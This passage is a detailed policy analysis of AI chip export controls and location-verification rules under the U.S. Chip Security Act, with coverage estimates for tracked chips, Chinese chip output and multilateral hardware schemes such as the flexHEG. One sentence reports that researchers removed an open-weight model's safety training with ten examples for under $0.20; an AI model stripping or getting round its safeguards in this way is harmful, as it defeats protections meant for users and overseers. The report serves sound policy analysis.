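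The Clipper comparison also fails because alternative AI chips are in short supply. Someone who disliked Clipper could switch to other software the same day, whereas in late 2026 a buyer who dislikes tracked AI chips has to queue for other chips that depend on the same scarce memory. Clipper is a better guide to what happens without compulsion once buyers have good alternatives. A standard, government purchase orders and export privileges together were not enough to get it widely adopted.

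### Easier export terms as a reward

The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) raised the possibility of a similar reward. It stated Congress's view that tracking could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. It asked the Commerce Department to recommend easier terms for compliant chips, but did not require the department to grant any.

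If the scheme were purely voluntary, a firm that refused to join would keep applying for export licences on the existing terms. The reward for joining would therefore work best when those terms are strict, because a firm would lose little by refusing if officials approved most applications anyway.

The defence bill released on 8 December 2026 would limit what chip firms could gain from sales to China. According to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), Commerce would have to refuse every licence to sell the most powerful chips to companies from China and other countries of concern, and it could not change the performance threshold for 18 months. For less powerful controlled chips, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number supplied to American customers. A designer that supplied 200,000 units of one such chip to American customers could send at most 100,000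 to China, even if it tracked them. The allowance would shrink as American customers moved to newer models.

The Commerce Department could already make tracking a condition of an export licence. Exporters of advanced AI chips need its permission, and current law contains no presumption that they will get it, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A mandate would mainly remove the department's choice about whether to require tracking.

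### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was introduced on 8 May 2025, and the House version followed a week later. In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, its lead House sponsor, drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a detailed version for the annual defence bill.

The act covers chips and computers in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which are for advanced AI hardware, and close equivalents. The June amendment narrows this to products "designed or marketed" for data centres and excludes ordinary central processors and network switch chips. This exempts laptops and games consoles, but it could also exempt powerful gaming cards that a buyer installs by the thousand in a data centre.

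The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, ships it on to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already running in Malaysia would not need a mechanism until somebody moved it to another country or passed it to another user. The amendment excludes chips in the United States, so the government could not use the act to enforce a rule on training runs there.

Exporters would have to make sure that their chips complied, which in practice would put much of the work on designers such as Nvidia. A foundry would have no duty to provide a mechanism unless it also designed the chip. Commerce could still request information from anyone who helped design, make, sell, guard or distribute the chips, in order to maintain its records. CBO expected supplying this information to cost companies without an export licence a combined total of less than $214 million a year, because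 they would already have it. The $214 million is a legal threshold, and the estimate does not include the cost of tracking itself.

The act's term "chip security mechanism" is much broader than a feature in a chip. The June amendment lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
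- location checks that measure signal delay, using secure software or firmware
- any other method or combination that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The statements suit American cloud companies with data centres abroad. These companies would have to certify that they kept continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal, but would not need to send location signals.

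The original bill required licence holders to report promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached a different user or had been the target of tampering. The committee's March 2026 text, as Rehman quotes it, requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that simply stopped responding could therefore trigger a report, even without evidence of diversion. If 5% of a million tracked chips stopped responding each year for harmless reasons and nobody resolved the cases first, Commerce would receive 50,000 reports a year. CBO expected the act to require only ten additional employees, who would also write regulations and process licences.

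The original bill had no clause on kill switches. It even told Commerce to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them, and ways to verify what work a chip was doing. The June amendment drops both topics from its list. It also says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.)

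The June wording prevents anyone from reading the act as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid kill switches, although the Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" them. Commerce keeps its other enforcement powers, so it might still try to require a kill switch under another law. Designers could also add one voluntarily. The clause therefore gives foreign buyers no guarantee against remote shutdown.

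### From the May 2025 bill to the December text

Successive drafts gave companies more ways to comply and gave the Commerce Department more freedom. The deadlines below run from the day the act becomes law, except where the table lists a different starting point.

| Clause | May 2025 bill | House committee text, March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Every covered chip must have location verification | A mechanism must reliably verify diversion, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
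| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Do audits count? | No, the chip needs location verification | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting of problems | Required within 180 days | The final rule, due within one year, must require it | The final rule may require it |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year, then a requirement within two more if Commerce finds them appropriate | Study within two years, then an optional requirement within two more | Same as in March |
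| Record of chips and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

A U.S. House of Representatives redraft (2025) dated 29 August already contained the one-year deadline. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The vote shows broad support for tracking, but the approved text no longer required tracking to take place on the chip.

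In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the act, despite significant opposition from the technology industry. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

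The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), released on 8 December, requires AI chips exported for data centres to have a mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted, according to 부산일보. That purpose and the limit to data centres match the June amendment better than the May 2025 bill. The newspaper does not give the deadline or the accepted mechanisms. In November, Newsroom America described a draft that would accept inspections, company statements or location signals. After a year and a half of loosening, a return to compulsory location checks in the December text seems unlikely.

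The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had approved the three chip measures the week before. The House could vote that week, but the Senate would still have to pass the bill and the president sign it. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got the GAIN AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. This time, the House's final version already included the tracking requirement.

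### How much the Commerce Department could decide

Under the June wording, Commerce would have to require a mechanism within a year but could choose which one. It could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and add countries to the list of destinations to which diversion is illegal. One administration might require daily location checks in Southeast Asia and yearly audits in Europe, while another might accept yearly audits everywhere. Both could claim to comply if their methods gave "reliable verification" of diversion, a phrase the amendment does not define.

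An audit or inventory needs no new hardware, since an auditor could visit a data centre and check its chips against the exporter's list of serial numbers. If Commerce accepted audits everywhere, the act could reduce smuggling without adding a governance feature to any chip. The amendment also says that nothing directs Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver would address competition from a foreign rival that the penalty cannot reach, but it would do so by releasing American designers from the rule.

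A designer that refused to comply could not lawfully export its covered chips. The amendment treats a violation as a breach of the main export-control law, punishable by the same fines that TSMC risked over Sophgo and, if deliberate, by prison. It also adopts that law's administrative procedures, which exempt most of Commerce's decisions from ordinary court review. Outsiders who thought yearly audits were too weak would therefore have little chance in court and would have to persuade Commerce or Congress.

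### Inspections and deadlines

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date can remove evidence before the auditors arrive, so nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice.

How much this matters depends on how the owner cheats. If smugglers have taken chips to China for good, the chips will be missing on any date. A scheduled audit would find the gap unless the owner borrowed other chips to fill the racks, and checking each chip's signed identity would expose the substitutes. Scheduled visits are much weaker against an owner who moves chips out and brings them back in time. Suppose that inspectors instead make r unannounced visits a year at random times. The chance that they miss chips that are away for t years is:

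e^(−r × t)

With two visits a year, chips that are away for six months escape notice about 37% of the time (e⁻¹), and chips away for a whole year about 14% (e⁻²). Rehman accepts that the word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could fix this problem in its regulations.

Rehman also criticises the long deadlines, which she attributes to industry pressure. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 with the June wording, Commerce would have to give Congress a report by 29 July 2027 and a proposed rule by 27 September. The first mechanisms would become compulsory by the end of 2027, six months later than under the original bill. At the rate estimated earlier, Nvidia would sell roughly 2.2 million data-centre GPUs in those six months, though many would stay in the United States and the act would not cover them.

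Supporters of flexibility can point out that Commerce would have to decide who runs the servers, how to protect the records and what to do in countries that restrict sending data abroad. A rushed rule could commit every exporter to a method that nobody had tried at full scale. The Action Fund says that working prototypes of location checks already run on the H100, which weakens the industry's objection that tracking may be infeasible. Some data centres keep their machines off public networks for security, and the Action Fund argues that they could comply through audits and company statements.

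That is a good argument for allowing a choice of methods, but it doesn't justify making reporting optional, since an isolated data centre can still report missing chips. Commerce could keep the choice and hold every method to the same standard, such as a 95% chance of detecting within 30 days that 5% of a site's chips are missing. A daily signed reply could meet that standard, but quarterly audits would be too infrequent.

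The latest date for stronger mechanisms would be the end of 2030. CNAS estimates that developing hardened hardware would take up to four years, so the time allowed is not unreasonable in itself. The word "may" is a bigger problem, because a designer deciding in 2027 whether to put new circuits into a 2030 chip would not know whether Commerce would ever require them.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

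TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. Ordinary US export law still covers some of them because they contain controlled American parts, software or technology. For most destinations, this content must make up more than 25% of a foreign-made product's value, so a $30,000 chip with $3,000 of it (10%) would not be covered.

The foreign direct product rule closes this gap with a test based on how a chip was made. A chip meets this production test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is. Nearly every leading-edge chip meets it, because nearly all advanced factories use American machines to deposit, etch or inspect chip layers, and most designers use American software. A second test concerns where the chip is going or who will receive it.

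Suppose a European company designs an AI accelerator, orders it from TSMC and ships it from Taiwan to a buyer in China. The seller needs a US licence even though no American company takes part in the sale, because TSMC used American tools to make the chip and China is a restricted destination. If the company ships the same chip to its own data centre in France, the destination test may not be met, in which case the shipment needs no licence under the rule. A tracking mandate based on the rule would not cover that shipment either, unless Commerce widened the test.

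The foreign direct product rule was little known until 2020, when the US Commerce Department rewrote it to cut Huawei off from TSMC and other foreign factories. In October 2022, Commerce added a version for advanced AI chips and supercomputers. The MATCH Act would put similar pressure on allied toolmakers.

The rule works on companies such as TSMC that depend on American machines and customers, but it puts much less pressure on a Chinese company that Washington has already blacklisted. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law, because Huawei had probably used American technology without permission. The warning could deter a bank or cloud company with business in the United States, but Washington had no comparable way to make Huawei add a location check. Wider use of the rule also gives foreign chipmakers a reason to replace American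 tools, and chips made without those tools could eventually fall outside the rule.

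## How much of the world's computing power would be covered

Even if every firm within the law's reach complied, many AI chips would lack the governance feature. At first, most of these would be chips installed before designers added the feature. Suppliers outside the agreement, mainly Chinese ones, would keep making chips without it. Some chips from participating suppliers would also be diverted before anyone could enrol or check them. Diversion matters less for offline licensing, which works wherever the chip is.

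### Estimating the covered share

Suppose that the world's installed computing power grows by a factor g each year, that old chips stay in use, and that the feature became standard in new chips t years ago. The stock has since grown by a factor of g^t, so the older chips now make up g^(−t) of it:

share made since the feature became standard = 1 − g^(−t)

Only participating suppliers include the feature. Call their share of production p, and assume that it was the same when the older chips were made. If firms can retrofit a fraction r of those suppliers' older chips, for example through a firmware update, then:

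coverage = p × [(1 − g^(−t)) + r × g^(−t)]

If the stock triples each year, the feature has been standard for two years, participants make 90% of new computing power and firms can retrofit half of their older chips:

0.9 × [(1 − 1/9) + 0.5 × 1/9] = 85%

Without retrofits, coverage would be 80%. It could never rise above 90%, because outside suppliers would still make a tenth of new computing power.

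The formula slightly underestimates coverage because it ignores that some old chips wear out, but the error is small while growth is fast. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

### The latest growth rates

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 20 million at the end of 2025, so the total grew by a factor of about 3 that year.

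Growth has since slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The stock's growth already seems close to that rate, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they may only reflect a pause before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the figures.

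In the table, p is always 0.9. The lowest growth rate represents a hypothetical slump, and 2.3 is Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate for Nvidia chips alone since 2019.

| Yearly growth (g) | After 2 years, no retrofits | After 2 years, half retrofitted | After 4 years, no retrofits | After 4 years, half retrofitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 76% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
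| 2.3 | 73% | 81% | 87% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 70% | 72% | 81% |

At the latest growth rate, coverage after two years is 83% with retrofits and 76% without. Retrofits add more coverage when growth is slower, because older chips remain a large part of the stock for longer. After two years, retrofits add 5 percentage points if the stock triples each year, but 20 points in the slump.

A two-year design delay would reduce coverage most in the early years. Suppose firms agree in January 2027 to add the feature. If they could add it at once, coverage at the latest growth rate would reach 76% by January 2029 without retrofits. If the new design took two years, no chip would have the feature by then without a retrofit, and retrofitting half of the participants' chips would bring coverage to 45%. By January 2031, the delay would reduce coverage only from 88% to 76% without retrofits, or from 89% to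 83% with them.

Coverage also depends on the kind of computing. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, because newer chips have improved faster at that work than in raw arithmetic. At that rate, new chips would displace old ones sooner, and coverage would reach 86% after two years even without retrofits.

### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the same number as Huawei's own expectation for 2026. Epoch AI built up its estimate from the memory available for each model:

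| Model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

These chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's estimated output for the year is 5.9 million chips, each much more powerful than Huawei's, for a total of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

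Memory is the tightest constraint. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out during the year. After that, production depends on smuggling and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach about 11%.

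SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is a second constraint. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei cut the 950's two processor dies to about 400 mm² each, from about 665 mm² in the 910C.

Analysts disagree about how much SMIC holds Huawei back. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC's advanced lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. In what it called a conservative forecast, it put those lines at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) suggested instead that SMIC was struggling, and that TSMC might have made most or all of the dies in earlier Ascend chips. Epoch AI, whose view lies between these, thinks that memory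 limits Huawei now but that the weakness of each chip will matter more by 2028. If Huawei responded by putting more processor silicon beside each unit of memory, SMIC's output could become the limit.

The chip counts have been even more uncertain. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire included 800,000 as a deliberately high estimate, and Epoch AI later estimated the same number. For 2026, he considered 1 million and 2 million chips, and Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two. But even with 2 million chips, he put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power, so the disagreement about chip numbers makes little difference to the coverage estimate.

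Huawei's output could matter more by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, equal to 12% to 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

### Who has to take part

These estimates give a more realistic value for p. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to about 50 million H100-equivalents during 2026, Chinese designers supply about 4% of the increase. An agreement that included every designer outside China would therefore have a p of about 0.96. If the stock kept growing at the latest rate and half of the older chips were retrofitted, coverage would be 88% after two years. The example's p of 0.9 is closer to the value under the optimistic Chinese scenario for 2030.

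Losing a large American designer would reduce coverage more than China's absence would. Google's TPUs made up roughly a fifth of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If their share of production is similar and both China and Google stayed out, p would fall to about 0.76 and coverage to 70%.

Diversion reduces coverage by a smaller amount. If a share d of participants' new chips escapes the checks, coverage falls by:

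p × d × (1 − g^(−t))

The estimated 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 represent about 2% of the computing power added in those years if each was as powerful as an Nvidia H100, or 6% if each was a newer B200. With p at 0.9 and growth at 2.5, setting d to 5% lowers coverage after two years from 83% to 79%.

China also has many chips made by participating designers. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, including China's own chips. That would be roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Beijing stayed outside the agreement, nobody could count on retrofitting the participating designers' chips there. Large legal sales would add to their number. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale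 look unlikely, as Nvidia doesn't include them in its forecasts.

### Whether the uncovered chips are enough

A percentage can hide a very large number of chips. Suppose the feature had become standard at the end of 2026, when the stock was about 50 million H100-equivalents. After two years of growth at 2.5 times a year, with the example's p and r:

total stock = 50 million × 2.5² ≈ 312 million

older chips without a retrofit = 0.9 × 0.5 × 50 million ≈ 22 million

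chips from outside suppliers = 0.1 × 312 million ≈ 31 million

The feature would cover 83% of the world's computing power, but the chips without it would still amount to roughly 54 million H100-equivalents, more than the world's entire stock two years earlier. Outside suppliers would add to the uncovered amount every year, but the older chips would not.

Whether this is too many depends on the activity that the agreement is meant to limit. The largest training run in a list of key findings by Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it averages 40% of that speed for 90 days, the number needed is:

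5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹² × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 160,000 H100s

The uncovered chips could do more than 300 such runs at once. To leave too few for even one, an agreement would need to cover more than 99.95% of the stock:

1 − 160,000 ÷ 312 million ≈ 99.95%

No plausible combination of growth, participation and retrofits gets close to that. An agreement could still succeed with less coverage, because uncovered chips scattered among thousands of companies are hard to assemble into one fast cluster. A regulator could also monitor the largest old data centres in other ways, such as inspections.

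Chips from outside suppliers are easier to concentrate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an operating data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. This is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but it matches the largest one Epoch AI had recorded as of August 2024. In theory, the Huawei data centre could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

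Actual performance would probably be worse, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The software gap may be shrinking. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of its V4 model's training, though it is unclear whether this included the compute-intensive first stage or only later adjustments.

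Covering a smaller share would be enough to limit activities that need far more chips. If providing an AI service to a whole economy took 100 million H100-equivalents, the 54 million uncovered ones would be too few. Coverage of 83% could also be enough for rules aimed at the largest American developers, if those developers rely mostly on covered chips.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

The number of chips needed for a given ability falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If the computation needed falls by a factor a each year while the stock grows by a factor g, the uncovered share that an agreement can tolerate shrinks by a factor of (a × g)^t. Suppose a is 3 and g is 2.5:

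(3 × 2.5)² ≈ 56

After two years, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take about 18,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 160,000. Coverage would have to exceed 99.99% to prevent such a training run. The value of a is only illustrative, but with any value above 1, a fixed level of ability becomes harder to contain each year.

The calculation is less discouraging if the aim is only to limit the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would need 25 times as many chips after two years, or about 4 million H100-equivalents. An agreement would then need to cover about 98.7% of the stock to leave too few uncovered chips for one such run. That is still well above 83%, but assembling 4 million uncovered chips in secret would be very difficult. Petrie and colleagues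 accordingly list as a limitation of the flexHEG that it could govern only the frontier of AI.

Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to a Stanford report cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which explains only about a factor of two. Smaller models, better software and price competition probably account for most of the rest.

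Someone with uncovered chips may not need to train a model, because developers release open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best of these about four months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. According to Gomes, people can run smaller versions on consumer hardware, and researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing. Covering every data-centre chip would not prevent that kind of misuse.

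Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit on training out of date. They propose that experts regularly revise the limit, lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. Regulators would need the power to change the limit quickly, as the European Commission can with the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. A lower limit would cover smaller training runs on covered chips, but it would also bring more ordinary users under the rule. It would have no effect on uncovered chips, which could do more each year as algorithms improve, even without new hardware.

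## What rival states would need in order to trust the same chips

A governance feature could reach China through one-sided or mutual enforcement. In one-sided enforcement, the United States and its allies control a feature in the chips they sell, and a Chinese buyer must accept the feature or not buy the chips. In mutual enforcement, each side puts the feature in its own chips, including those it uses at home, and lets the other side check that it works. The Chip Security Act is one-sided because its June 2026 wording excludes chips in the United States.

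Proposals often combine enforcing export controls with building trust between rival states, though one chip design could hardly serve both purposes. O'Gara and colleagues mention using location checks to deactivate chips in export-controlled countries. They also hope enforcement would build "confidence in mutual compliance" and so encourage countries to cooperate, but they want "democratic nations" to agree on the rules, which would leave out China.

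| | One-sided enforcement | Mutual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules | The exporting government, through the designer | Both sides together |
| Which chips have the feature | Exported ones | Both sides' own chips |
| How much of the design is public | As much as the designer likes | Everything that the other side has to rely on |
| Who might cheat | The buyer | The buyer, the designer and both governments |

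One-sided enforcement works as long as buyers need the chips and cannot break the feature. A mutual agreement can also fail merely because one government believes the other can cheat.

### The H20 summons

The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia developed for China after the US export restrictions of 2023. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Reuters then reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

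On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator also demanded supporting documents, citing Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information (China Daily, 2025).

The regulator gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking functions, and American AI experts had said that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) connects the lawmakers' call with Bill Foster's tracking proposal of May 2025, and DW connects it with Senator Tom Cotton's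 bill of the same month. Neither reason shows that the H20 contained such a function. If the technology was mature, Nvidia could add it, but the regulator published no technical evidence that it had done so.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). It repeated the denial in its August post against kill switches.

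By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged its use for government and national security work, including work by private companies. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described guidance rather than a ban.

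The effect on sales is hard to isolate. Nvidia's revenue from companies based in China fell by about a fifth in the year to January 2026, but Washington blocked the H20 for about three months of that year. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning served that goal whether or not officials believed it.

### Why Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter

No customer could have confirmed Nvidia's denial by testing the chip from outside. Suppose that a hidden circuit shuts the chip down when it receives one particular 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need:

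2¹²⁸ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁹ seconds, or about 10²² years

Only someone who could study the design and compare it with the silicon would have a realistic chance of finding the circuit.

The denial was also about chips that Nvidia had already made. Nvidia signs the firmware that its chips accept, and it has to obey American law. The original Chip Security Act, introduced less than three months before the summons, had raised the idea of modifying illegally acquired chips. A Chinese official who believed Nvidia could therefore still worry that a later update would add a shutdown function. American proposals to control the chips gave Beijing a sound reason for distrust even if no backdoor existed. Washington had reasoned similarly when it restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment because of what Beijing might later order the company to do.

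### China's position in 2026

Chinese officials have continued to object to American control over chips. Chow reports that when the chip bills advanced in July 2026, a Chinese embassy spokesman told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

The November remote-access rule drew a stronger response. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

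These statements are about export controls, and they neither reject nor propose a feature that both countries would adopt. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by the Tsinghua University researcher Dong, is more relevant. Dong objects that the standards used to judge an advanced American model come mainly from US institutions, and that outsiders learn little about who did the assessment. The same complaint would apply to a chip feature that American companies designed and American officials approved.

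Distrust has not ended Chinese demand for American chips. In November 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several Nvidia H200s despite US export controls. The spokeswoman said she was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretning national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). If the reports are true, at least one Chinese buyer cared more about the chips' performance than about the risk of a backdoor.

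### The flexHEG as a shared system

Petrie and colleagues designed the flexHEG partly to take the place of a neutral inspector. They argue that rival states could in principle let such an inspector check their data centres, but that the major powers are very unlikely to find one they would all trust. The device could confirm a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computing to train" without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

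The two governments would then have to trust the device, and several companies help to make it.

| Stage | Whom both sides must trust | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer and its software vendors | Read the published design and process it again with other software |
| Manufacture | The foundry, such as TSMC or SMIC | Monitor the factory and take sample chips apart |
| Key insertion | Whoever runs the factory equipment | Have each chip create its own secret while both sides watch |
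| Enclosure | The packager | Pick units at random before and after sealing |
| Operation | The data-centre operator | Compare the machines with an international register |
| Rule changes | The states that sign updates | Require signatures from several of them |

Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open for anyone to audit, and suggest building the guarantee processor from an existing open design such as Caliptra. Before either side relied on equipment already in use, its experts would review the other's design decisions and investigate any that the makers could not justify.

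The design of the AI chip inside the enclosure could stay secret, which makes the idea more acceptable to Nvidia and Huawei. A hidden function in the chip would have trouble sending information past the guarantee processor unnoticed. But it could still respond to a trigger concealed in ordinary data, for example by corrupting the chip's results. A state that feared sabotage as well as spying would want to examine the AI chip too.

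**Sample chips.** A published design is little use if the foundry makes something else, so Petrie and colleagues would also take sample components apart. The number needed depends on how many altered chips the inspectors want to be able to find. A secret project of the size that worries Petrie would need about 10,000 unlocked chips. If a million chips included 10,000 altered ones, or 1%, a random sample of 299 would give a 95% chance of including at least one:

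1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%

At $50,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost about $15 million. To find 1,000 altered chips among a million with the same confidence, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples, worth $150 million. States could afford either. Inspectors would have to take the samples from working data centres, since a dishonest manufacturer could send them only good chips. Inspectors might not recognise a flaw in the common design, even though every sample would contain it.

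Sampling also requires access to the factories. Petrie and colleagues expect that all relevant foundries would need monitoring, and that the makers of the security components would have to keep production of those components separate from their other production. Chinese inspectors would then need to visit TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, and Taiwan's government would have strong reasons to refuse. American inspectors would need access to SMIC while the United States was trying to limit SMIC's growth through allied toolmakers. Both foundries might accept inspectors from a neutral country more easily, but the two states would then have to trust those inspectors, and the device was meant to remove that need.

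The tamper-proof enclosure is the part most likely to look like a kill switch, because it can destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit that detects tampering separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Inspectors could confirm this from the design and samples.

An enclosure that stops owners from tampering with a chip also stops honest owners from inspecting it. The operator of a Chinese data centre who suspected a backdoor could not open a sealed chip without ruining it, and so would depend on checks made before the packager sealed the unit. Each government would also have to assume that its rival was trying to break the enclosures in the rival's own country, and even today's best enclosures might not withstand an attack by a state.

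### Who could change the rules

In the multilateral version of the flexHEG, several states would have to sign any change to the rules. Suppose that n states hold one key each and that a change needs k signatures. A group of n − k + 1 states can then block any change by refusing to sign. With five states:

| Signatures needed | States that can change the rules | States that can block a change |
|---|---|---|
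| 3 | Any 3 | Any 3 |
| 4 | Any 4 | Any 2 |
| 5 | All 5 | Any 1 |

If the five were the United States, three of its allies and China, China could be outvoted unless all five had to sign, which would give every state a veto. The United States and China would probably agree on few changes, so a rule based on a fixed amount of computing would soon be out of date.

The veto becomes more dangerous because flexHEG chips must be updated every three months. If each update needed every state's signature, one state could stop all the chips, including its rivals', by refusing to sign for three months. The designers could avoid this by letting any one state renew the existing rules and requiring all the signatures only for a change. But a security fix would be a change, so the chips would keep running with the flaw for as long as one state objected.

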